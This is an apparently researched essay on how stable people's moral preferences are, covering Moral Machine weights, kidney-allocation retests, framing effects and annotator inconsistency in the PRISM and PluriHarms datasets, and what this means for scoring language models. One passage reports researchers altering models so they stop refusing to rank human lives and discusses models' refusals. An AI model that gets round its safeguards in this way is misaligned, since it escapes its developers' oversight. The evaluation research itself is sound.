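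Awad and colleagues leave open whether the methods are different views of one stable set of preferences or draw out different parts of preferences that haven't yet settled. The answer seems to vary by attribute. People want cars to save more lives under every method, and nearly all reject distinctions by gender or status when they can. Preferences about age remain unsettled, since four in five people chose to treat ages equally when a survey offered that option, but most visitors who could have put the slider in the middle favoured the young.

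### Why gender looked weak

Bigman and Gray say that their forced-choice results closely match the Moral Machine's. Both show a preference for saving women, but it is much larger in Bigman and Gray's results. There, 87.7% chose to save women, which corresponds to a weight of 0.877 − 0.123 = 0.754. The Moral Machine's weight for age was only 0.49, and gender ranked below age, seventh of nine factors.

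Most of the difference probably comes from what else people could consider. A question that mentions only men and women gives them nothing else to consider, so even a slight preference decides the answer. In the Moral Machine, one group always died if the car went straight and the other if it swerved. The groups could also differ in whether they were crossing legally or riding in the car. The software assigned these circumstances at random, so visitors who based their decisions on them would spare women about half the time, and those decisions would add nothing to the weight for gender.

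Suppose that gender decides a share q of the crashes between men and women, that people save women in 87.7% of those, and that other circumstances decide the rest. The weight is then

$$w_{\text{gender}} = q(0.877 - 0.123) + (1-q) \times 0 = 0.754q$$

If q is one fifth, the weight is only 0.15, so the same people could give a lopsided vote on a question about gender alone and show a weak preference in the conjoint analysis.

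*How does the method change what we measure?* (Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues, 2019), an experiment on how to present such dilemmas, found both patterns in one group of people. Participants, mostly students, chose which of two obstacles in the road to spare, and the obstacles varied in age as well as gender. Participants saved women in about 60% of cases, children in about 90% and the elderly in about 10%. But the researchers' statistical model, a relative of the Bradley–Terry model, put the advantage of being female at 3.0 in the first study. Taken at face value, this means that a typical participant choosing between a man and a woman of the same age would spare the woman 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 95%, of the time. Participants saved women less often overall because differences in age often decided the choice.

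Sütfeld and colleagues ran two studies, with 85 and 93 participants, mainly to compare text with virtual reality. They varied whether people read a description or saw a realistic road, whether they used a headset or an ordinary screen, and how long they had to decide. The choices were mostly similar. In the second study, participants valued elderly people more in realistic scenes than in text, and age mattered less when they had under two seconds to respond. This is good evidence that the Moral Machine's simple drawings didn't create its main results. The studies provide little evidence about the missing option, because every version offered only two choices.

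### Scoring language models against the clicks

The Moral Machine's weights later became a target for language models. Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, gave up to 50,000 written crashes each to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, calculated each model's nine weights, and measured their distance from the human ones:

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{9}\left(w_i^{\text{model}} - w_i^{\text{human}}\right)^2}$$

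A smaller distance counts as better alignment. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to 19 models and 107 languages, using a similar distance over six attributes. They treat the human decisions as the "ground truth" for alignment, but add that the data describe how people respond and don't prescribe what systems should do.

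The choice of target can reverse which of two models looks better aligned, as an example using only gender shows. Suppose one model ignores gender, so its weight is 0, and another always saves women, so its weight is 1. Bigman and Gray's two-option group gives a target of 0.754, which is 0.754 from the first model and 0.246 from the second. In the three-option group, only 2.1% of people wanted the car to favour either sex. Even if they all favoured the same one, the target would be only 0.021 from 0, so the first model is at most 0.021 away and the second is at least 0.979 away.

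The published scores penalize a gender-blind model much less than this, because gender has a small weight in the conjoint data. They give a larger penalty to models that always save women. Jin and colleagues found that, of their six attributes, gender correlated most strongly with a model's overall misalignment (0.87), and that badly misaligned models tended to protect women too much. An equality target would also give those models worse scores. Age is a bigger problem, because a model that ignores it is 0.49 from the Moral Machine's weight but at most about 0.20 from a target in which 80% of people want equal treatment. The distance score would penalize such a model for following the German rule.

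A low distance can also mean that a model has no preferences. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (Vida, Damken and Lauscher, 2024) tested models in ten languages and found three that answered more or less at random. Their average error against the human weights was between 0.32 and 0.34, close to the best model's 0.30 and much lower than the 0.67 of Llama 3 70B, which had strong preferences of its own. Many of the human weights are modest, so random answers are never very far from them.

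Researchers often remove the third option for models too. Takemoto excluded answers that didn't clearly pick one of the two cases, which left out about a fifth of the answers from the smaller Llama 2 model and almost all of those from a larger one. Vida and colleagues had to drop every Llama 2 model because safety training blocked all their prompts. Jin and colleagues wrote the beginning of the model's answer, up to the words "it should save", so that the model had to name a group. They also altered some models to stop them refusing, and these then scored closer to people. A score that improves when a model stops refusing to rank human lives is an odd measure of alignment, although a model may refuse only because it avoids talk of killing, rather than because it favors treating people equally.

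Other tests of models' preferences face the same problem. In a pilot for *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), a study of altruism, every model chose the "Balanced" option every time, and the researchers replaced it with a forced choice. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that 24 models, when asked for their preferences, gave neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. Some evidence suggests that forcing a choice does little harm. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), which tests models for social bias, found that adding a neutral option rarely changed their preferences by more than 5 percentage points. When models did take a side, it was much the same side as before. Forced answers may therefore be a fair guide to which side a model favors, but they can't show how often it would give a neutral answer if it could.

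The 2018 weights are still in use. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, compared 75 model configurations with them and found that making a model ten times larger reduces its distance from the human weights by about 21%. He describes this as improving moral judgment. Some of it may be an improvement, since the total distance falls when a model moves closer to people on saving more lives, which they endorse under every method. But it also falls when a model moves closer on social status, a preference that the Moral Machine's own visitors rejected when they used the sliders.

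In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) asked four models which person a robot should help first, such as a chief executive or a homeless patient who both need a rehabilitation session. Using the Moral Machine's weights for the United States, China, Japan and Mexico, they tested whether the models' answers put the countries in the same order as the human data. This test relies on a weaker assumption, because the sizes of the preferences don't have to carry over from deadly crashes to queues. They acknowledge the risk of reusing a measure in a new setting.

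If an equality option weakened every country's preferences by the same proportion, the countries would stay in the same order. Bigman and Gray tested only Americans and Britons, so their results can't show whether this would happen. The effect of the word "freedom" varied by country in the experiments on it, which is a reason to doubt that the order would hold. Status is one of the three attributes in the robot test, and the country scores for it come entirely from visitors who had to choose between an executive and a homeless person.

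## Kidney allocation and the same question asked again

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) used a question about kidney transplants to find out whether people repeat their moral choices. There are fewer kidneys than patients who need one, so somebody has to choose who gets a transplant, and a patient who isn't chosen may die waiting.

In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of imaginary patients and said which patient in each pair should get priority for the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient: how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain, how long they had waited, how many hours a week they could work after the transplant, how much they drank before diagnosis, how many violent crimes they had committed, how overweight they were, and how likely their body was to reject the organ. Participants could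 complete up to five sessions, which lasted about 22 minutes each and were two days apart on average.

Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients between left and right so that people wouldn't recognize the repeats. In one easy pair, patient A would gain 15 years of life and B only 10, but B had the advantage on the other seven features. In the hardest pairs, each patient had the advantage on four features. In one of these, A had waited longer, could work more, had no criminal record and was a normal weight. B had four children instead of two, would gain five more years of life, didn't drink and was slightly less likely to reject the kidney.

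### How often people changed their answers

For each repeated pair, the patient someone chose more often is their usual choice. Response stability is then

$$\text{response stability} = \frac{\text{times the person made their usual choice}}{\text{times they saw the pair}}$$

A participant who finished all five sessions saw each pair ten times. If they chose A eight times, their response stability was 0.8 and their instability was 20%. The lowest possible stability is 0.5, which requires an exact tie, so a person who tossed a coin every time would usually score higher. On average they would score about 0.62 over ten answers and 0.66 over six.

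Average instability ranged from 6% to 20%, depending on the pair of patients, and was lowest for the easy pairs. An instability of 20% is more than halfway from perfect consistency to choosing at random. People also wavered more when their answers to other questions implied that they valued the two patients about equally.

Keswani and colleagues also looked for changes in the rule behind people's answers. They fitted a statistical model to each person's answers from a single session to estimate how much weight the person gave to each feature. They then used the models from two sessions to predict the person's choice in each of the same 10,000 random pairs. Model stability is the share of pairs on which the two models' predictions match, corrected for chance as in Cohen's kappa. If the predictions match on 80% of pairs and would match on 50% by chance, model stability is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5),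 or 0.6.

Models from sessions further apart agreed less, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). Converse found no such decline in his interviews and inferred that people were guessing. The small decline here suggests more than random wavering, but boredom with the task could explain it as easily as people rethinking their values.

Unstable people were also harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues divided participants at the median on both kinds of stability and trained AI models to predict their choices. With models trained on one person's answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. With a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers, it was 5 points higher. Much of this gap was inevitable, because no model can reliably predict an answer that the person doesn't reliably repeat. But for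 people unstable on both measures, a model trained on one session usually made more errors as time went on, whereas random wavering alone would have kept the error rate constant.

The analysis covers the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, or 29% of the 1,410 recruited. Of those recruits, 1,227 passed the attention checks and 132 completed all five sessions. People who return for a third session are probably more careful than those who leave, so the figures probably understate how much a typical recruit's answers would change. Some may also have stayed for the money and answered without thinking. The attention checks would have caught only the most careless of them, because each check had an obvious answer, with one patient who had no years of life to gain and whose body was certain to reject the kidney.

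### Simpler rules or random answers

The median splits produced four groups. Of the participants, 147 were stable on both measures and 153 were unstable on both. Another 49 gave stable answers to the repeated pairs but had fitted models that changed, and 55 gave unstable answers but had stable fitted models.

Both groups with stable answers appear to have simplified their rules. In later sessions their choices depended on fewer features, and the most important feature counted for more. Someone might begin by considering each patient's number of children, waiting time and criminal record, and end up mostly choosing the patient with more children. The trend was modest, with correlations of about −0.2 between session number and how widely people spread their weight across features. Attrition may explain part of it. If people who considered many features were more likely to quit, the average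 spread would have fallen even if nobody had simplified their rule.

For the 153 people who were unstable on both measures, the fitted models used many features throughout, and the features that mattered kept changing. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people may have treated each pair as a new problem, or that their answers were partly random. They answered faster than the 55 people with unstable answers but stable models, which hints that they thought less about their answers.

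Random answers alone could produce both patterns. A model fitted to 60 coin tosses will have small, accidental weights on many features, and those weights will change in the next session. The patterns therefore don't show that these people had complicated moral views. The measure of how far their models had shifted also adds up the changes from session to session, so it can only rise. Comparing this group with steadier groups gives better evidence than the rise itself.

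Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, had included a control for this problem in two smaller kidney studies. They analysed 19 people in one and 52 in the other, with up to ten sessions over two weeks. To see how much disagreement the modelling itself created, they simulated participants who followed a fixed rule perfectly, such as giving the kidney to whoever had waited longer and using other features only to break ties.

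In the second study, models fitted to the same participant's answers from different sessions disagreed on about 11% of pairs for the simulated participants and 20% for the real ones. So more than half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions might come from fitting each model to only 60 answers. Correcting for chance, as the larger study did, doesn't remove this error.

Models of different people agreed on 73% of pairs, only slightly less often than models of the same person from different sessions. This comparison probably understates how well people agree with themselves, because Boerstler and colleagues trained the models of different people on all of each person's sessions, which made them more precise than the single-session models used to measure self-agreement.

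The repeated pairs provide clearer evidence and need no model. In the second study, people made their usual choice over 99% of the time on three uncontroversial pairs and 86% to 88% of the time on three controversial ones. Only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on all six pairs. In the most evenly divided pair, one patient got 53% of all choices, yet people made their usual choice 86% of the time on average, so most of the near-even split came from disagreement between people.

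Accidental selections don't explain the changes. After each choice in the second study, a window showed participants which patient was about to get the kidney and let them go back, and they went back less than 2% of the time. Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes either. On the evenly divided pair, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds on average) than when they made it (9.1 seconds).

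### The same dilemma a week later

People also change their answers to moral dilemmas that don't involve kidney allocation. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people to rate, on a seven-point scale, whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five in each of six dilemmas, then asked them again six to eight days later. People changed 49% of their ratings, and 14% of ratings crossed from one side of the scale to the other.

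This 14% is the rate at which two answers differ, while the kidney figures are rates of departure from a person's usual answer, so they aren't directly comparable. Someone who makes their usual choice 90% of the time will give different answers on two occasions 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The two lines of research give fairly similar results once the measures are matched, although the kidney task had no midpoint for undecided people to choose.

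Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that people expect more consistency in morals than in tastes. Nobody minds if a friend orders pasta one day and pizza the next, but someone who condemns capital punishment on Monday and approves of it on Tuesday owes an explanation. Having heard a better argument would be a good one. Philosophers don't object to judgments that change for that reason, so the researchers tested whether it explained the instability they had found.

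Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked participants to judge the dilemmas a third time, and 241 gave usable answers. The odds of changing a rating between the second and third rounds were about three times as high if the person had already changed it between the first and second. If people had changed their minds for a reason, most of the new ratings should have lasted. Only 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about any dilemma after thinking or talking about it. Even if every rating these people changed is counted, reasons would account for only about a sixth of all changes.

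People may not notice or remember why they changed their judgments, and they have little reason to look for arguments about a runaway trolley. Still, this is the most direct test in any of these studies of whether such changes reflect growth or noise, and the results favour noise.

Another possibility, suggested in a post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, is that people hold contradictory intuitions that are each quite stable. As in Zaller and Feldman's theory of survey answers, someone might always feel both that five lives outweigh one and that killing is wrong.

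### What wording and order add

A retest repeats the same question, but in practice the wording and the surrounding questions also vary. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, estimated how often such differences change a moral verdict. In one experiment she included, people judged a man who lied to sell a faulty car, in one version to a stranger and in another to a friend. When the stranger version came first, 88% thought it worse to cheat the friend, compared with 66% when the friend version came first. She took the difference, 22%, as the chance that the order had determined someone's verdict. Averaged over the studies that found an effect, the chance was about 20%, so about 80% of verdicts would have stayed the same.

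She argues that 80% is probably reliable enough to give moral intuitions some initial credibility, and that intuitions about everyday moral questions should be more reliable than those about strange dilemmas. But a difference between two groups shows only the net change. Suppose 60% of people approve of an act under one wording and 40% under another. It could be that 20% would switch from yes to no and nobody the other way, or that 30% would switch from yes to no and 10% from no to yes. Random wavering also cancels out when the groups are compared, so the 80% can't be the chance that someone would repeat their verdict next week under a new wording.

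For this reason, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that researchers need to show the same people both versions. They did so for four types of framing and concluded that the results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. Demaree-Cotton notes that it is also unclear whether everyone is swayed a fifth of the time or a fifth of people are swayed every time. The retests suggest the first, at least for ordinary wavering, since 54% of participants crossed the scale's midpoint on at least one of the six dilemmas but few did so on three or more.

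Her average also leaves out questions that ask people to choose an option instead of judging it morally, such as Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. These questions often show larger effects, which matters for alignment because preference labels are also choices. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues found that changing the method of asking could reverse which of two acts people judged more moral, just as Lichtenstein and Slovic had found that it could reverse which of two bets people preferred.

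Experts did no better in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), which compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. In versions of the disease problem, 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble when the question described deaths and 32% when it described lives saved. That gap of 47 percentage points compares with 40 for the other group, a difference well within chance.

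The order in which participants saw the cases also affected their judgments. They compared pushing a man in front of a runaway boxcar with diverting the boxcar onto a track where it would kill someone. Across both groups, 24% rated the two acts as equally good or bad when they saw the diversion first, compared with 45% when they saw the push first. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about such cases were no less affected. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had earlier found, in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), that order could also change which general principles philosophers endorsed, but the later study didn't reproduce this for the main principle it tested.

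Half of the participants in the later study had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They spent roughly twice as long on the boxcar cases, but the effects were no smaller. Schwitzgebel and Cushman say they were surprised and are still inclined to think that some level of expertise would protect people, though they haven't found it.

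### Which answer should count?

Suppose two people each choose between the same two kidney patients, A and B, ten times. One answers AAAAAABBBB and the other ABAABABAAB. Both have a response stability of 0.6, usually chose A, and chose B last, even though the first person seems to have changed their mind and the second seems never to have settled on an answer.

Using the latest answer makes sense for the first person if they learned something. Keswani and colleagues note that people may start with complicated rules and simplify them as they work out what they care about, so their later choices would reflect better-formed preferences. For the second person, the latest answer is just another draw from a mixture. The dilemma retests suggest that most changes are of this second kind, so always trusting the latest answer would often replace one passing response with another.

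Using the most frequent answer is the natural remedy for random error, and it works well when someone chooses A nine times in ten. It requires asking everyone repeatedly, though, and it would hold the first person to a view they may have abandoned. It also records a preference for A in the second person, who may simply be indifferent. Boerstler and colleagues point out that an indifferent person can choose differently each time while following a perfectly consistent strategy. The honest label would be "either", which a forced choice doesn't allow. (The patients, of course, are not indifferent.)

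In principle, a person's most reflective answer has the best claim to be the standard, but it is hard to identify. Time spent is a poor guide because people take longer over close calls, where they also waver most. Instructions to reflect didn't make the philosophers' answers more stable, but fifteen seconds is very little time for reflection. A fairer test would give people days, opposing arguments and a look at their own contradictory answers. Even then, a lasting change of mind isn't necessarily an improvement, since a persuasive friend or chatbot could cause one with bad arguments.

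We can't tell from the choices alone whether the first person learned or got tired. They may have decided after three sessions that waiting time matters most, or they may have been sick of comparing eight features and picked the easiest one to check. Either way, they would choose the same patients, use fewer features and become more consistent. A developer who wants to follow growth but avoid fatigue therefore wouldn't know whether to give the later answers more weight or less.

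Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices. They tried this on a small scale by asking participants who completed all five sessions how much each feature had influenced them. Those with the most stable answers tended to name more features than they seemed to use when choosing. This could be because they got tired and fell short of their own standards, or because they like to sound thorough.

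A longer break could help test whether people adopted a simpler rule because they were tired. If they went back to weighing many features after a month off, fatigue would be the likelier explanation. If they kept the simpler rule when rested, and could defend it to someone who disagreed, there would be a much better case for treating it as what they think.

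## Conflicting ratings in the PRISM and PluriHarms datasets

The kidney researchers could measure instability because they deliberately showed people the same patients again. Datasets for training and testing AI systems rarely include such repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for cases where someone had rated nearly the same thing twice. They report that people often contradicted themselves. Some of their evidence supports this, but several of their best-known figures also include cases that aren't contradictions.

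For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, hold 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models. The instructions steered about two-thirds of the conversations towards people's values or a controversial subject. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without displaying it. The model with the highest score then continued the conversation, giving two answers at each later turn.

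The 100 people who rated harm for PluriHarms saw each of its 150 prompts only once. To create the prompts, Li and colleagues had a language model rewrite each of 5,692 requests as 11 versions, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. They kept at most two versions of each request.

### Counting contradictions

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. To measure similarity, they converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Identical texts score 1, and they required a score of at least 0.90 in PRISM and at least 0.70 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two ratings were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

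They also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs, while 19.9% of all pairs were inconsistent. Both figures could in principle be correct, though they seem hard to reconcile, because the overall rate counts every pair equally and the median counts every person equally. Suppose one person has 80 pairs, 8 of them inconsistent, and four people have 5 pairs each, 3 of them inconsistent. Then 20 of the 100 pairs are inconsistent, but the median person's rate is 60%.

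The paper's appendix suggests a different explanation. In it, the same 0.90 threshold gives 43,933 PRISM pairs, of which 54.9% are inconsistent. The median and the paper's reported average gap of 23.7 points for PRISM both appear to come from this much larger pool. An average that high is very unlikely in the smaller pool, where four in five pairs differ by less than 15 points.

The larger pool may contain few real repeats, because 1,500 people are unlikely to have typed that many near-identical prompts. The pairs could instead come from comparing the four answers to each opening message with one another. That gives six pairs per conversation, or about 48,000 over 8,011 conversations, and somewhat fewer because models sometimes failed to respond. If most of the pairs came from there, a 15-point gap usually means that someone liked one answer more than another, which is what the sliders were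 meant to record. This is an inference from the numbers, but it is a good reason not to quote 56.4% as the rate at which people contradict themselves.

### The same answer with two scores

The smaller PRISM pool has a similar problem, so Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed it down. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of those had identical answers. In the other 70, people had given different scores to different answers. The researchers then kept only pairs where the same model had written both answers, which left 44. This last step seems unnecessarily strict, since participants didn't know which model they were rating. The two scores in the remaining pairs differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average difference of 35.

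They sorted the cases into four categories: non-attitudes, constructed preferences, real but unsettled preferences, and measurement artifacts, which were ratings that suggested confusion or carelessness. They distinguished non-attitudes from constructed preferences by whether the content gave people any basis for a preference. The table shows how the categories relate to what people had typed.

| What the person had typed | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Measurement artifact | Real but unsettled |
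|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Greetings, thanks and the like | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual questions | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of taste or judgment | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Moral or political questions | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing and other tasks | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 25 (57%) | 14 (32%) | 4 (9%) | 1 (2%) |

Someone typed "Hello", a model replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and the person rated this exchange three times, at 10, 50 and 100. One person gave ratings of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which the researchers use as an example of a constructed preference. Another person gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that only repeated their question. The researchers suspect that this person hadn't read the reply the first time.

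The pattern in the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ghafouri and colleagues used the content to decide the type. Once they had judged that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, they were almost bound to count a large gap between two ratings of a greeting as a non-attitude. They treat the pattern as a sign that their types capture something real, but they acknowledge that the sorting was a matter of interpretation and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference could produce the same ratings.

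The slider may also have contributed. Kirk and colleagues found that scores clustered at 1, 50 and 100, and they attribute the cluster at 50 to people not moving the slider. Four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues describe include a rating of exactly 50, so the middle rating of "Hello" may not be a judgment. The ratings of 10 and 100 are harder to explain this way. Perhaps the person thought the greeting was fine and didn't care where they put the slider, but that is close to what the researchers mean by a non-attitude.

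Some of the 44 pairs may not come from separate occasions. After the first turn, one model wrote both answers on the screen, and it could easily have given the same reply twice to a message as short as "Hello". Someone who had to rate two identical answers side by side might have scored them differently because the task seemed to call for a comparison. The difference in scores wouldn't show that their opinion had changed over time.

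The 44 cases also can't show how often people are inconsistent. The researchers selected them because the scores differed and don't report how many identical answers received similar scores, so nobody can calculate test–retest reliability from them. Greetings and factual questions make up 26 of the cases, and moral or political questions only 4. People are more likely to type "Hello" twice than to repeat a question about abortion, so these counts don't mean that opinions about greetings are less stable. But the cases provide very little evidence about the value-laden judgments that most worry Ghafouri and colleagues.

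### Similar requests, different harm ratings

The PluriHarms figure of 35.7% comes from only seven pairs of prompts, which nearly all of the 100 people rated. One researcher read the pairs and judged that three made equivalent requests in different words and that the other four each had one prompt that was more harmful than the other.

For the three equivalent pairs, 70.8% of people's ratings were within 15 points of each other, 12.5% were 16 to 30 points apart, and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the gaps of more than 30 points as constructed preferences, set off by the wording. The rate varied a great deal by pair:

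| Subject of the two prompts | Average rating of each | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---:|---:|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding safety controls in a nuclear reactor | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

One person rated the first reactor prompt 100 and the second 0. Both are requests for ways to push a reactor past its safety limits, so a 100-point gap is hard to defend. A smaller gap is easier to justify, because the first prompt mentions ignoring alarms, which sounds like sabotage, while the second mentions maximizing power output, which sounds more like engineering. People rated the first about 15 points higher on average, so many of them evidently noticed a difference.

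The security prompts also differ, since one asks how a researcher would look for weaknesses "without exploiting them" and the other asks for detailed steps. In one of the four unequal pairs, the researcher had treated a stated protective purpose as a reason to rate a prompt as less harmful, so it seems inconsistent to ignore such a purpose here. Li and colleagues' method of making the prompts adds to the doubt, because if two similar prompts began as the same request, the language model probably wrote them to represent different levels of harm.

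The four unequal pairs raise a more serious problem with the 35.7%. In 27% of these comparisons, or about 106, people rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers thought they should. The first count included all 106 among its 240 inconsistent pairs. For example, one prompt asked how a school records grades, and another asked what personal details it keeps about its pupils. Half the raters scored the broader request, about personal details, more than 15 points higher.

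A narrower count in the same paper is more useful. In 47 of the 673 comparisons, people rated equivalent prompts more than 30 points apart, and in another 31 they rated the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. Together these make up 11.6% of the comparisons. Some of the 31 are very hard to explain as considered judgments. One person gave 100 to a request for a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a request for a longer, more graphic version.

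Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a survey in which 15 people rated two reworded pairs of harm prompts, among other items. Two people changed at least one rating by 15 points or more, but the sample is too small to estimate reliably how common the effect is.

### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

Contradictory ratings matter most to a developer if they change the final labels. Ghafouri and colleagues write in their abstract that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of harm prompts and shifts average ratings by over 13 points. The filtering uses a different measure of inconsistency, which doesn't compare repeated or reworded prompts.

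To calculate it, they sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or child harm, using labels on which three language models agreed. For each person and each theme with at least five prompts, they then calculated

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of that person's ratings}}$$

with random sets of the same size as the theme. A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings vary as much within the theme as across the whole dataset. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a sign of weak or absent preferences, and a low ratio as a sign of stable ones.

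But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Li and colleagues show versions of a request about guns that range from a question about the legal steps for buying one to a request for a smuggling guide. It is sensible to rate the first near 0 and the second near 100, but that spread raises the rater's ratio, so someone who rated both at 90 would seem more consistent.

The ends of the scale make this worse. Suppose two people rate ten prompts, and both give 0 to the five harmless ones. The other five belong to one theme, and the first person rates them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. The second person is stricter and would rate each one 40 points higher, but the scale stops at 100, so they give 60, 80, 100, 100 and 100.

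| | Average of all ten ratings | Variance within the theme | Variance of all ten ratings | Inconsistency ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| More lenient person | 30 | 1,000 | 1,444 | 0.69 |
| Stricter person | 44 | 320 | 2,293 | 0.14 |

Both people might repeat their own ratings exactly next week, but the stricter person looks far more consistent because their ratings bunch up at 100. Dividing by each person's own variance doesn't correct for this, since the harmless prompts keep that variance high.

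Ghafouri and colleagues found a strong negative correlation (−0.65) between people's inconsistency ratios and their average harm ratings. They conclude that unstable annotators are more permissive, but the ceiling could produce at least part of that correlation even if everyone were equally stable. The published analysis can't separate the two explanations.

In the body of the paper, the 13-point figure also has a different meaning from the one the abstract implies. It is the 13.19-point difference in average rating between annotators with below-median ratios and those with above-median ratios. If the two groups are the same size, the overall average lies halfway between their averages, so removing the high-ratio group would raise it by only about 6.6 points.

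The 18.6% comes from a simulation. For each prompt, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and recorded whether most of them had rated it above 50. Drawing only from the low-ratio half, which filters out the less consistent annotators, changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) compared with drawing from everyone. Drawing only from the high-ratio half changed it on 11. The published 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two counts, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%.

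Even 11.3% is difficult to interpret without knowing how many verdicts would flip if the annotators were split into two random halves. Li and colleagues aimed for 64% of the PluriHarms prompts to be in the middle of their harm range, so many verdicts may be close enough for almost any change of annotators to flip them. The filter also selects stricter people, who would naturally condemn more prompts. The simulation shows that the choice of annotators matters, but not that instability caused the flips. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering or reweighting annotators would improve a reward model.

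### Carelessness and better statistics

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the inconsistent ratings, because the inconsistencies persist among annotators who passed attention checks and rated clear cases consistently, and because they vary with wording and content.

Attention checks alone can't rule out lapses in concentration as a cause of the conflicting ratings. Li and colleagues excluded eight people who failed at least one of three checks, but the task took a typical participant 65 minutes, and most people's minds wander in that time. Someone who loses concentration on 5% of prompts would pass all three checks 86% of the time (0.95³), yet would lose concentration on one or both prompts in about 10% of pairs.

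The two Goldman Sachs prompts give a rough estimate of how often people rated carelessly. Both ask for harmless public information, so almost nobody has a reason to rate them far apart, yet 5% of people rated them more than 30 points apart. If people were careless about as often on the security and reactor prompts, carelessness would explain roughly a fifth of the large gaps there. People may concentrate less on technical prompts, but carelessness seems unlikely to explain most of the rest.

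A more technical objection is that statisticians can already model messy ratings, for instance by extending the Bradley–Terry model with a separate parameter for each annotator or by allowing some items to be noisier than others. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models could fit the data but reply that different kinds of instability need different remedies. Developers should discard or discount a rating if the person has no preference, and improve the question if the preference depends on its wording. A model that treats both problems as noise of different sizes doesn't show developers which remedy to use.

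That argument seems right, and it doesn't depend on the disputed figures. They also argue that ordinary noise models are badly suited to inconsistency that leans towards permissive ratings. This is less convincing, because the ceiling may have created the pattern, and because a model with a setting for each annotator's strictness could easily handle it.

No model can determine from a single rating whether the person would repeat it. To check this, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing annotators 5% to 8% of their items again. They estimate that repeating 5% of a 10,000-rating job at 50 cents a rating would add $250 to a $5,000 budget.

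### Asking again after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, includes a small planned retest. Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history. The same model wrote both answers, but it had access to notes about the participant for only one of them. Participants could rate either answer "much better" or "slightly better", or rate the two about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

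They preferred the same answer in 51 of the 75 cases, or 68%. Agreement was 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had first called an answer much better and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, a difference of this size could easily be chance, though it makes sense that strong preferences would last longer. Some of the changes may have been mild, since moving from "slightly better" to "about the same" counts as a disagreement.

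The researchers had picked pairs of answers that differed substantially, so these weren't trivial choices. If ties are ignored, someone who makes their usual choice 80% of the time will agree with their own earlier choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). In the larger kidney study, people made their usual choice about 80% of the time on the least stable pair of patients. On this limited evidence, preferences between chatbot answers may be about as changeable as the hardest choices about who should get a kidney.

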